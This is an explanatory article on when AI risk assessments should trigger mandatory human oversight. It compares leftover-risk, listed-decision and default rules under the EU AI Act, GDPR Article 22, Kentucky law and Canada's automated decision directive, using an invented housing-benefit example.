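# When an AI risk assessment should require human oversight, and what counts as a risk that cannot be reasonably mitigated by other measures

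## What the rule says and the terms it uses

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means any arrangement by which people monitor, correct, override or stop an AI system in use. Under many laws and official guidelines, whether a person has to take part depends on a risk assessment, in which an organisation works out what harm its system could do and how far it can prevent that harm. A typical case is a public agency that wants software to decide housing benefit claims. AEPD's *TechDispatch Human Oversight* (2025), a briefing on the website of Spain's data protection authority, lists eligibility for social benefits among the decisions that organisations increasingly leave to automated systems. A wrong approval loses the agency money, but a wrong refusal can leave a household without a home, so the agency must decide before using the software whether an official has to review the refusals.

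The rule is that if a risk is significant and foreseeable, and other measures do not reasonably mitigate it, a person must take part in the decision or be able to stop it. The trigger is the finding that makes human involvement compulsory. This statement of the rule combines several official wordings, so anyone who cites a particular law for it needs that law's own text.

### The parts of the rule

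Significance combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, divides severity into scale, scope and irremediability in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. Scale is the gravity of the harm, scope is its reach, such as how many people it affects, and irremediability is the limit on restoring those people to their earlier position. The OECD wrote the guidance for companies, but the method also suits an agency. In one of its examples of scope, which is close to the agency's own case, biased recommendations from a system in government welfare services lead to thousands of families losing financial aid. For housing benefit, irremediability matters as much as scope. A claimant who loses money because of a software mistake but wins it back on appeal within three weeks has lost fairly little. If the landlord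 evicts the family in the meantime, the same mistake causes a loss that no back payment can undo.

A foreseeable risk is one that a careful organisation would expect from what it knows or could find out. The OECD includes harm from a system's intended use and from "reasonably foreseeable improper use or misuse". In one of its scenarios, a company sells software that monitors workers through cameras, emails and internal messages, and a buyer uses the results to dismiss people it suspects of organising a union. That buyer had a reported record of fines for union-busting and for monitoring staff without consent. The OECD judges that the seller contributed to the harm, partly because of the product's design and partly because it sold to that buyer. A university obtained the same software for a productivity study and then used it on its own employees. There had been no such warning about the university,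 and the OECD does not consider the seller to have substantially facilitated that abuse.

Legal writers also limit the duty to what is foreseeable. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* describes a duty on providers (organisations that develop and supply AI systems) to anticipate reasonably foreseeable misuse. An article in JOLT Digest, an online publication of Harvard's law and technology journal, draws on American negligence law and confines the duty of precaution to a foreseeable risk, "not just any". The benefits agency is a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system, and it also needs to consider misuse by its own staff. For instance, staff with a backlog might run the software on self-employed claimants when the provider tested it only on people with a regular wage.

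"Other measures" are safeguards that do not depend on a person judging individual cases. The agency could have the provider redesign the software, test it on old files, limit it to simple claims, block refusals where income records conflict, or tell claimants in plain words what evidence is missing. A right of appeal to an official is not one of these measures, because the official has to judge the individual case, so it is a form of human oversight after the refusal. A risk is "reasonably mitigated" once such measures have reduced it as far as the applicable standard of reasonableness requires, but lawyers and regulators dispute what that standard is.

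Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that someone who can only watch a system cannot reduce its risks. They say an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to see when and how to use that power, control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job. Some legislators have begun to write some of these requirements into definitions. One bill in the Illinois General Assembly defines "meaningful human review" as review by trained people who understand the system's limits and have authority to "approve, deny, or modify" what it recommends. Review by an official who sees each refusal on a screen but cannot change it would not meet that definition.

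### From hazard to decision

A risk assessment starts with the hazards, which are the ways the system could do harm. For the agency, these include outdated income data, a model that reads foreign payslips badly, and staff who use the software outside its tested range. The assessor then estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be, applies the available safeguards, and judges the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the chosen safeguards in place. The decision about whether and how to use the system comes only after these steps.

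Some invented figures make the steps easier to follow. Suppose the software would refuse 10,000 claims a year and a trial on old files puts the share of wrong refusals at 4 per cent:

10,000 × 0.04 = 400 households wrongly refused each year.

The agency corrects its income records and has the software request missing payslips before refusing anyone. In a second trial the error rate falls to 0.5 per cent, which leaves about 50 households wrongly refused. Suppose the agency treats more than 100 wrongful refusals a year as a significant risk. It must bring in an official if it applies the rule to the 400 wrongful refusals expected before safeguards, but not if it applies the rule to the 50 expected after them.

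The phrase "other measures do not reasonably mitigate it" means that the need for human oversight depends on the residual risk, which is the risk left after other safeguards are applied. This gives providers and deployers an incentive to improve their designs, since good design can remove the need for a reviewer, but it also makes the answer depend on an organisation's estimate of how well its own safeguards work. Assessing risk before safeguards is still useful for deciding which systems to examine closely. Where a company cannot examine every system in depth, the OECD suggests a short questionnaire for all new systems and a fuller examination of those that show signs of high risk. An agency could sort its systems this way and still use the residual risk to decide which ones need a reviewer.

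The assessor has to leave human review out when judging whether the trigger applies, and include it afterwards when judging whether the whole arrangement is good enough. Otherwise the reasoning can easily become circular. Suppose the agency skips the technical improvements and assumes that a reviewing official will catch eight wrong refusals in ten. The expected number of wrongful refusals falls from 400 to 80, which is below the threshold, so the assessor concludes that no significant risk remains and that nobody has to review refusals. But the expected number is that low only if an official reviews them.

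That later judgement can still be negative. When severe harm is occurring or significant harm is imminent, the OECD advises stopping development and deployment until the organisation can manage the risk sufficiently. So the agency can choose not to use the software for refusals at all, and a rule about human involvement should not obscure that option.

A single threshold also simplifies a good deal. The OECD asks companies to monitor both unlikely but very severe harms and likely but milder ones, and a count of households does not distinguish between them. A total of 50 also does not show whether the errors are spread evenly or fall almost entirely on recent immigrants.

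### In the loop, on the loop and in command

With a human in the loop, a person must approve or decide before the system's output takes effect. At the agency, an official would read each proposed refusal before the letter went out. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) gives the example of software that screens candidates for a clinical trial, with a researcher confirming its selections. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The paper's example is software that processes reports of non-serious side effects and passes the ones it cannot interpret to staff. The paper recommends a human in the loop for medium and high risks and a human on the loop for low risks.

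Overall human command applies to the system as a whole. People decide whether to use it, for what purpose and within which limits, and they can withdraw it. The head of the benefits agency exercises command by allowing the software to refuse claims on income grounds only, reading the error figures every quarter, and ending the contract if they get worse. Writers use these terms loosely. Kandikatla and Radeljić describe command as ultimate authority over a system's objectives, but their example is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects the software's safety predictions in a trial, which is hard to tell apart from a human in the loop. *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (2024), restating the levels proposed by the European Commission's expert group on AI, defines the human in the loop as intervention at every stage of the AI lifecycle, which is much broader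 than approving a refusal. A rule therefore has to specify what the person may do and when, not just name the type of oversight.

Each arrangement has a drawback. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval of every decision as the strongest control but also the slowest, and says it turns into rubber-stamping when volumes are high. Monitoring keeps the speed but relies on vigilance, which fades, and people who review only aggregate performance learn of harm to individuals late. The book recommends combining the arrangements according to the stakes. For the agency, that could mean command over the whole scheme, monitoring of routine approvals, and an official's signature on refusals that exceed a certain sum or affect vulnerable claimants.

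These arrangements differ in timing and in what the person looks at. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs, such as a radiologist correcting an AI-written report for one patient, from systemic oversight, in which people watch results across many cases and change the system or how an organisation uses it. For example, a designer might notice that accuracy is drifting and retrain the model. The paper adds a compliance layer and gives the example of a hospital officer who orders retraining based on patient reports.

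The distinction matters for the 50 households. An official who reads one file can spot a misread payslip but is unlikely to notice that most of the wrong refusals concern immigrants, because that pattern appears only in the totals. A monthly fairness report can reveal the pattern, but it does not help a family whose claim the software refused earlier that month. Sterz and colleagues define oversight more narrowly, treating performance monitoring and engineering decisions as separate jobs that an overseer may also hold. If a rule requires human oversight and uses the wider definition, an agency could comply by employing an analyst with a dashboard, without any official ever looking at a refusal.

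### Three forms of rule

The design of the rule determines whether the agency's assessment decides anything. Under a leftover-risk rule, the residual risk determines whether a person must take part. The closest official wording is in Article 14 of the EU AI Act, quoted in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). Under that article, oversight of high-risk systems is to prevent or minimise risks, "in particular where such risks persist despite the application of other requirements". The words "in particular" mean that oversight also covers other risks. The phrase "reasonably mitigated or eliminated" appears in Article 9, reproduced in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, but there it defines which risks the provider's risk management must cover, so it does not establish a duty of human review.

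Kentucky has a looser version of the rule for its state agencies. Under the Kentucky Legislature's *Duties of Artificial Intelligence Governance Committee*, in force since March 2025, agencies must have policies requiring "review and intervention by humans dependent on the use case and potential risk". The head of the state's technology office must also consider and document the potential risks, a mitigation strategy, and how much human interaction a system should have. These are nearly all the elements of the composite rule, but the text doesn't make the amount of human review depend on the risk that remains after mitigation.

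A listed-decisions rule names the decisions that need human oversight, whatever the result of the assessment. These are usually consequential decisions, meaning those with legal or similarly serious effects on someone's work, credit, benefits, health care or liberty. An Illinois bill, the *Meaningful Human Control of Artificial Intelligence Act*, would bar public employers from using automated decision-making for specified functions without "meaningful and continuing human review". The *New Hampshire State Use of AI Policy* requires the same level of oversight for critical decisions and high-stakes interactions as would apply without AI. In *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?*, a survey of American legislation, Khan (2026) reports a new Washington law that requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a health care benefit. If housing benefit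 refusals were on such a list, an official would have to review them even if the trial had found no errors.

Under a default rule, a person takes part unless that is impracticable or would serve little purpose. California's Senate Bill 833, as summarised by LegiPlex, comes close to this for critical infrastructure: staff would have to approve any action an AI system proposed before it took effect, "except as provided". Oregon's guidance for state employees is milder. According to the State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), a reviewer should be able to declare before release, "If this is wrong, it's on me", though checking a sample may be enough for repetitive work such as converting scanned pages into text. Uses flagged as higher-risk need more detailed review requirements. Under a default rule the benefits agency must justify leaving the official out, whereas under a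 leftover-risk rule somebody must first establish that a significant risk remains.

The wording varies as much as the structure. Khan found American bills that call for "oversight", "meaningful review", "affirmative review", "involvement" or "intervention", and others that prohibit "solely relying" on AI. Some bills involve a person from the outset, and others only on request or on appeal. Two agencies could both report keeping a human in the loop even if one has an official decide every refusal and the other has an official answer complaints.

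People disagree along similar lines about what the law should require. Some think it should require human oversight only for risks that remain after other measures, while others think certain decisions need it whatever the assessment finds. More sceptical people would not count human review as a safeguard until tests have shown that reviewers catch the system's mistakes.

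## The view that a person is needed only for risks other measures leave behind

Supporters of this view treat human oversight as one safeguard among several, and rarely the first to try. They think an organisation should remove a danger if it can, contain it if it cannot, and ask people to watch for trouble only where a serious danger remains. For the housing benefit software, the agency would correct the income records and improve how the system reads foreign payslips before assigning officials to read refusals.

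### Design first, vigilance last

The order comes from machine safety. A metal press can crush an operator's hand. The manufacturer can narrow the opening so no hand fits. If that would make the press useless, the manufacturer can add a guard that stops the press whenever someone reaches in. The warning label and the operator's care come last. ISO (2003), the international standards body, explained this ranking in an earlier edition of its machinery standard. It said that safe features of the machine itself are "likely to remain effective", whereas even well-designed guards may fail, people may bypass them, and users may ignore the instructions. ISO/IEC (2014) guidance for writers of safety standards extends the same three steps to many kinds of products and systems.

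This reasoning applies fairly well to software. Correcting an income record protects every claimant whose file depends on it, however busy the staff are, whereas an official has to notice the mistake separately in each file. An article in Crisis Response therefore argues for moving from oversight, which assumes that errors will occur and someone must catch them, to guardrails that keep errors from arising. Guardrails still take a good deal of human work, but people do it earlier, when they define the objectives, identify the trade-offs and test the model under realistic conditions.

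Reviewers' time is also limited. In the invented example of the agency, about 50 of the 10,000 refusals a year are still wrong after the technical improvements. If an official needs half an hour per file, reading all of them takes 5,000 hours, or roughly three full-time posts. That is 100 hours for each wrong refusal, even if the officials catch every one. If 1,000 of the refusals rest on foreign payslips and 40 of the 50 mistakes are among them, reading only those files takes 500 hours, or 12.5 hours per mistake. Reading the other 9,000 would take 4,500 hours and find at most ten mistakes, at 450 hours or more each. An agency with one official to spare would therefore do better to start with the foreign payslips, although those claimants would then wait longer for a decision than everyone else.

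The shortage is worse for AI agents, which carry out long chains of actions by themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve each action and reserves human decisions for defined points.

Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim, who work on privacy and emerging technologies at the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, argue in an article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that many uses of AI do not need a human in the loop and that some get worse with one. A customer service chatbot that tells people where to find a form needs only periodic checks, because a user who lands on the wrong page can easily find the right one, and having a person check each answer would cancel the gain in speed. They expect constant human intervention to add errors when software removes noise from photographs according to fixed criteria.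 But they think a person may be necessary for approving a reimbursement.

Dinstein and Kim share the premise that reviewers belong only where they add something, but their test is closer to a list of decisions than to a leftover-risk test. They tell organisations to find where AI makes consequential decisions, such as those with financial, legal or health-related outcomes, and to put a person there in most cases. Under a strict leftover-risk rule, the company would also have to check how often the reimbursement software still makes serious mistakes after it has been improved.

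### The order of safeguards in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act comes close to writing the engineers' order into law. Its main duties apply to high-risk systems, which are AI systems in products already covered by safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, and stand-alone systems for uses listed in Annex III, including employment, education, credit assessment and eligibility for public benefits. The benefits software would normally count as high-risk. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the European Commission's online edition flags the passages that changed. Its *Article 9* and *Article 14* pages have no flags, so both articles still read as they were passed in 2024.

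Article 9 sets out the provider's risk management. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, estimates them for intended use and for foreseeable misuse, takes account of what it learns once the system is in use, and adopts measures against them. Article 9(5) puts those measures in order:

1. The provider eliminates or reduces risks through design and development "in as far as technically feasible".
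2. Where appropriate, it adds mitigation and control measures for risks that it cannot eliminate.
3. It gives deployers the required information and, where appropriate, training.

For the benefits software, the provider would first retrain the model on foreign payslips, then block automatic refusals where income records conflict, and finally warn the agency that the system was never tested on self-employed claimants. After these steps, the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must both be acceptable. The Commission's 2021 proposal required risk reduction "as far as possible", and lawyers disagree about what standard the final wording sets.

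Article 9(5) does not mention human oversight. *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), from VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, classes oversight as an external risk control that the provider must implement and verify within its risk management. That would put oversight in the second step. Article 14(2), however, directs oversight particularly at risks that persist after the Act's "other requirements" for high-risk systems have been applied. Those requirements cover risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, information for deployers, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

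The Act therefore refers to two different levels of remaining risk. Article 14(2) concerns the risk that remains before human oversight is counted, which at the agency is 50 wrongful refusals. Article 9(5) concerns the risk that remains after all measures, including oversight, which is 25 wrongful refusals if an official corrects half of the mistakes. A provider that keeps the two separate can use the first figure to decide how much oversight the system needs and the second to decide whether the result is good enough. But if it counts oversight among its risk management measures from the start, the official's assumed performance can make the risk look small before anyone has decided what the official should do.

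*Recital 73*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, makes the distinction between people and other measures even less clear. It requires the provider to identify oversight measures before the system reaches the market, including, where appropriate, built-in operational constraints that the system cannot override. On this reading, a constraint that stops the system from issuing a refusal when records conflict could count as an oversight measure, even if no official ever sees the file. Under a strict rule that requires oversight only for risks other measures leave behind, the same constraint would be an alternative to oversight.

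Under Article 14(3), oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. Light oversight can be enough for some systems. *Human oversight of AI systems*, published on the Polish legal website In Principle, gives the example of software that decides salary increases, where the overseer only checks that the results stay within a defined level of parity and does not analyse individual decisions. AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, gives the example of a smart insulin pump. If a faulty device misreads the patient's blood and the system proposes the wrong dose, the patient may inject it before anyone looks at a monthly report.

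Article 14(4) lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". They must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
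- intervene in its operation or bring it safely to a halt.

The agency's manual would have to explain that the software handles irregular incomes badly, and the screen would have to show which record led to a refusal. Officials would need ways to cancel a single refusal and to suspend all refusals. *Recital 73* adds that the system should, as appropriate, help overseers decide "if, when and how to intervene". A warning on files with two conflicting income records would help an official make that decision more than a stop button alone.

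### A minimum for every high-risk system

Article 14(1) of the Act requires providers to build every high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, however much risk other measures leave behind. Even if the trial on old files had found no wrongful refusals, the provider would still have to supply the means to monitor the software, reverse its decisions and stop it. Sterz and colleagues, who analysed the proposal before it became law, interpret "effectively" as a threshold for oversight measures, which must be capable of reducing risk. The size of the leftover risk influences how much oversight a system needs above that threshold, and what kind.

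The law firm Arthur Cox reads the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) to mean that a provider cannot avoid the requirement by adding a person and then arguing that the system is no longer high-risk. Human involvement does not change a system's purpose or area of use, so it does not affect the classification. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) describes the draft more narrowly, as ruling out the argument when the person cannot actually overturn the output. The difference matters when an official can overturn the output, because the system would still be high-risk on Arthur Cox's reading.

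Article 14's minimum is lower than it may sound. It requires a human who can override the system, which *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* distinguishes from requiring a human to be present. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) similarly classes the Article 14 overseer as a human on the loop, who can intervene but isn't needed for each decision to go through. The paper contrasts this with Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, whose wording seems at first sight to require a person in the decision chain. It also argues that well-implemented monitoring may protect people better than a person who is merely present. In its non-binding guide, AESIA requires human presence at some point in the process but considers intervention in every decision often neither possible nor desirable.

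So the benefits software could send refusals by itself and still comply, provided trained officials could monitor and reverse them and that oversight was enough for the risk. If many families could lose their homes, "commensurate" oversight might well require an official to approve each refusal.

Someone who holds the leftover-risk view strictly could object that even this minimum wastes effort on systems that already work well. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the Act more generally for asking too much of high-risk systems. The objection is weak for override and stop functions, because a provider builds them once for every buyer. It is stronger for deployers, who must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority under Article 26. For a small municipality with one benefits officer, that is a real burden even if the software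 rarely errs.

### The risks that Article 9(3) leaves out

Article 9(3) confines risk management to risks that "may be reasonably mitigated or eliminated" through the system's development or design, or through adequate technical information. The 2021 proposal had no such limit, which was suggested during negotiations by the Council, the body that represents member state governments. The limit means providers are not responsible for risks they cannot control, but those risks look very much like the ones that would call for human oversight under a rule that requires it only when other measures fall short.

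Suppose appeals at the benefits agency take nine months, so a wrongly refused family can lose its home before anyone hears its case. The provider can reduce wrongful refusals, but it cannot speed up the appeals. If that puts the harm from slow appeals outside Article 9, it is unclear whether anyone has to deal with it.

The wording suggests that Article 14 does cover a risk that no redesign can remove. The limit in Article 9(3) applies to the risks "referred to in this Article". Article 14(2) has its own scope, which is the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights that may emerge in intended use or foreseeable misuse, with no condition about whether design could reduce them. A risk that no redesign can remove also clearly persists despite the other requirements.

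The protection may still be weak in practice. Under Article 14(3), before the system reaches the market, the provider either builds in the oversight measures or identifies them for the deployer. A provider that has left slow appeals out of its risk file has little reason to design an alert for families facing eviction. The agency would then receive tools designed for the risks the provider listed, and would have to notice the missing risk itself.

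How many risks Article 9 leaves out depends on how broadly one reads "design" and "technical information". An override function is part of a system's design, so a risk that an official could reduce by using it is arguably one that design can mitigate. Technical information could include advice to delay the effect of a refusal until the appeal is over. On this broad reading, few risks fall outside Article 9. A provider also cannot know that a risk is beyond reasonable mitigation until it has examined that risk, which suggests that it should identify and evaluate every foreseeable risk before setting any aside. Otherwise it could find the overall residual risk acceptable by omitting a hazard it could not reduce.

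The deployer's duties fill part of the gap, though they hardly did in the 2021 proposal. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) found it strange that users of high-risk systems, now called deployers, had no direct duty of human oversight and only had to follow the provider's instructions. If those instructions were lax, the user was not liable for weak oversight. Under the final Act, deployers must assign competent people to oversight and suspend use if risks or malfunctions arise, according to VDE's summary of Article 26. The agency could not ignore evictions just because the manual never mentioned them. On the whole, Article 14 and the deployer's duties cover the risks that Article 9(3) leaves out. The Act is weaker on prior analysis, because on a narrow reading Article 9 does not require the provider to examine those risks before selling the system.

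### When the duties apply

These duties do not yet bind providers or deployers of high-risk systems. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the start date for stand-alone (Annex III) systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. The new date would apply to the benefits software. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for high-risk AI in regulated products.

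Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. The Commission requested the standards for high-risk systems in 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. One of the unfinished standards, EN 18229-1, is to explain how human oversight fits into risk management and may settle where an overseer belongs in the Article 9(5) order.

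Raposo considers the amendment more cosmetic than real and thinks the EU has mainly gained time. The wording of Articles 9 and 14 is unchanged, which supports this view for those two articles.

### Kentucky's duty to consider

Kentucky's looser rule comes from the General Assembly's *An Act relating to protection of information and declaring an emergency* (Senate Bill 4 of 2025). Its AI governance provisions bind only state bodies. A system is high-risk if it makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in one. A consequential decision has a material legal or similarly significant effect on services, costs or terms for a citizen or business. The rule would cover a state agency that used software to refuse housing benefit.

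The head of the state's technology office only has to consider and document how much human interaction a system should have. If the official concluded, with reasons, that a system needed none, this provision alone would not require any. An EU provider that reached the same conclusion would still have to build the means for people to intervene.

Another provision is stricter but ambiguous. Kentucky's AI governance committee must write policies that require human review and intervention "dependent on the use case and potential risk for all outcomes" of generative and high-risk systems. The phrase "all outcomes" suggests that a person must review everything these systems produce, including every draft letter, with the risk determining only how closely. But "dependent on" could also mean that low-risk outcomes need no review. The second reading is more workable and closer to a leftover-risk rule,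 though the text refers to potential risk rather than residual risk.

Kentucky relies more on disclosure. Its legislature receives an annual report that includes applications to use AI and the reasons for approving or rejecting them. When an AI system makes decisions about citizens, the agency must disclose the extent of human involvement and offer ways to appeal a consequential decision, although the law does not require a person to hear the appeal. An agency must also have a risk management policy that addresses bias before it uses a high-risk system for such a decision. Legislators and claimants can therefore see when an agency has chosen little human oversight, and object. The EU Act relies less on such objections because it sets a minimum level of oversight in advance.

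### The weakness of a last resort

The main objection to the leftover-risk view comes from the same ranking that supports it. Engineers rank human attention last among safeguards because they trust it least, yet under a leftover-risk rule, people must handle the risks that every other measure has failed to remove.

JOLT Digest uses the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 as an example of the vigilance decrement, the loss of attention that sets in when someone passively monitors a system that nearly always works. The safety driver had been streaming a television show. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. According to the article, the driver became a "liability sponge", absorbing blame that belonged to the design of the automation. It describes the same pattern in public administration,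 where social workers who use predictive software for housing benefits are often the first blamed for biased results.

Better software makes the monitoring harder. Suppose an official at the benefits agency reads 20 refusals a day. At the original error rate of 4 per cent, the official sees a wrong refusal on most days. At 0.5 per cent, the official sees one about every ten working days, and it is probably a mistake the technical checks could not detect. The official may also hesitate to reverse it. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* describes a leaked early draft under which overseers could decide not to use a system or its output without fear of negative consequences. The published proposal dropped that protection and stressed the user's discretion in organising its resources.

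Supporters can reply that human oversight can be well designed even if it is considered only after other measures. Gaube and colleagues describe it as a deliberate, evidence-informed layer of a system's safety infrastructure, involving staff, managers, organisations and regulators. An agency taking that approach would decide beforehand which files officials see, how much time they have and what happens when they disagree with the software.

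Selective review also partly solves the vigilance problem. In the invented example, 40 of the 1,000 refusals based on foreign payslips (4 per cent) were wrong. An official who reads only those files encounters mistakes as often as before the software improved, and so has a reason to stay alert. Reviewing every decision would spread the official's attention over thousands of correct ones. Whether reviewers would catch the mistakes has to be tested, but they have a better chance under the leftover-risk view than under a rule that sends them every file.

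The reply depends on the agency knowing where the remaining mistakes are. If they follow no visible pattern, the agency cannot assign its reviewers to the cases most likely to be wrong, and an official who has to read 200 files to find one wrongful refusal gives a family little protection against eviction. In that case Article 9(5) matters more than Article 14. If the overall residual risk is still unacceptable with an official reviewing the files, the provider should not supply the software for refusals.

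## The view that some decisions need a person whatever the assessment finds

Supporters of a fixed list of decisions that always need a person would want an official to decide every housing benefit refusal, even if the software had made no mistakes in testing. They think organisations owe people a human decision on matters such as liberty, health care and livelihood, and that somebody must be able to hear a claimant's reasons and answer for the outcome. They also worry that an assessment of average risk can miss unusual cases.

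### Dignity and error

These reasons mix an argument from error with an argument from dignity. The argument from error is that software gets some cases wrong in ways a person would notice, so it would not apply to a system that never made mistakes. The argument from dignity is that anyone facing a grave decision is entitled to have another person consider their case, however accurate the system is.

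*Better together*, an article on human oversight under the EU AI Act, calls human involvement in AI decisions "a normative and political choice". It suggests that people may choose to keep a role even if machines become able to do the overseeing. But one of its reasons is fairer outcomes, which is partly an argument about preventing errors.

The argument from dignity starts from an agency's power over a claimant. Suppose a woman misses a deadline because she was caring for her dying father. An official can understand her plea, use whatever discretion the law allows, and take the blame for ignoring it. Software might handle her claim correctly and reach the same result, but no person would have heard her or considered whether she deserved an exception.

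Answerability alone does not require a person to review each case. The head of an agency can answer in court or before a legislature for every refusal the software sends, without having read any of them. Supporters of individual review must therefore also argue that the claimant is entitled to a hearing, or that the person responsible for the decision must have known the case. Tina Orwall, a Washington state senator, relied on professional responsibility when arguing for a health insurance law. In Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026), she said only physicians should have the power to deny care because "they've taken an oath to do no harm".

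During a debate on AI in criminal justice, Ryan McDougle, the Republican leader in Virginia's Senate, objected to decisions that rest on predictions about a person, "not what the person actually did" (WMRA, 2025). The objection applies even to accurate predictions. It also applies to a judge who keeps a defendant in jail because of the same prediction, so adding a judge addresses the objection only if the judge also considers what the defendant did.

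The argument from error is that a low overall error rate can hide frequent errors in a small group. Suppose eight foster carers apply to the benefits agency each year, and the software mistakes their allowances for wages and wrongly refuses six of them. Those refusals add only 0.06 percentage points to the overall error rate, yet a foster carer has a 75 per cent chance of being wrongly refused. A trial that included no foster carers would not reveal the problem, but an official reading one of their files might notice it.

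A person reviewing individual cases can still miss patterns that appear only across many cases. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* cites a British visa application system that used nationality as a risk factor and was dropped after accusations of "entrenched racism". The article also argues that opaque systems keep people from challenging decisions. This gives claimants a reason to want an explanation as well as a reviewer.

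The arguments from error and dignity support different rules. If error is the only concern, better testing weakens the case for requiring a person, and a fixed list of decisions that need one is mainly a precaution against unreliable assessments. The dignity argument supports a list even when the assessment is sound, but it does not settle which decisions belong on it. Few people would demand a hearing over a parking permit, so legislators have to decide how serious a decision must be to require a person, and they have set different thresholds.

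### Article 22 of the GDPR

The best-known rule of this type is Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as a refusal of housing benefit does. The rule depends on the kind of decision and on whether a person takes part, so a very low error rate does not exempt an agency. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025) notes that the EU's earlier Data Protection Directive already regulated automated decisions and that the GDPR expanded the protection.

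Article 22 has three exceptions. An organisation may let software decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person has at least the right to obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. A benefits agency would normally need the third exception, so its claimants' access to an official would depend largely on the safeguards in the authorising law.

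*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's local councils, explains that human review helps determine whether a decision is "solely automated" and is also a compliance task in its own right. Article 22 does not apply if an official has real influence on each refusal before it goes out, but the agency needs an exception if no official takes part.

The EU's Court of Justice has read "decision" broadly. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. Article 22 can therefore apply to the score even if an employee of the lender signs the rejection. A risk score that officials at the benefits agency nearly always follow could likewise count as an automated decision.

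Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Before the change, Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* described the rule as a prohibition with narrow exemptions. The Act lets organisations use most personal data for significant decisions made by software alone if they offer safeguards, such as a way to obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The government calls this a "more permissive framework", according to *Automated Decision-Making* by the law firm Wiggin. Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told a parliamentary committee that the Act had "decimated people's protections", Computer Weekly reported.

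The change brings a person in after the decision instead of before it, which may be too late for a family facing eviction. The new text, *Automated individual decision-making*, also counts a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so a token signature should not exempt a decision from the rules. However, the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, has found evidence that organisations apply this test inconsistently.

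### Canada's impact levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* uses a score to sort federal systems into four impact levels. In the version in force in 2024, systems at Levels I and II could make decisions without direct human involvement, but a person had to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. Level III covers high impacts that can be difficult to reverse, and Level IV covers very high impacts that are often irreversible.

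The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The draft amendments, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the rule that a person makes the final decision at the two upper levels. They added that, at those levels, people would review the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness, and that people could override decisions at every level. Departments would also have to record overrides and use them to find and correct problems, so that one official's correction could help later claimants.

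The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, determines the impact level with 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points and 41 mitigation questions worth up to 77. A department deducts 15 per cent from its risk score only if it earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points. Level III begins at 51 per cent of the maximum risk score.

Suppose a federal benefits system scores 95 risk points:

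- without the deduction, 95 ÷ 169 = 56 per cent, which is Level III;
- with the deduction, 95 × 0.85 = 80.75 points, or 48 per cent, which is Level II.

In this case good safeguards remove the need for a human final decision. A system with 110 points, however, falls only from 65 to 55 per cent and stays at Level III. The deduction can take a system below Level III only if its original score is under about 60 per cent. Above that, a person must make the final decision however good the safeguards are. Canada's trigger therefore depends mostly on the stakes, with a small allowance for safeguards near the boundary.

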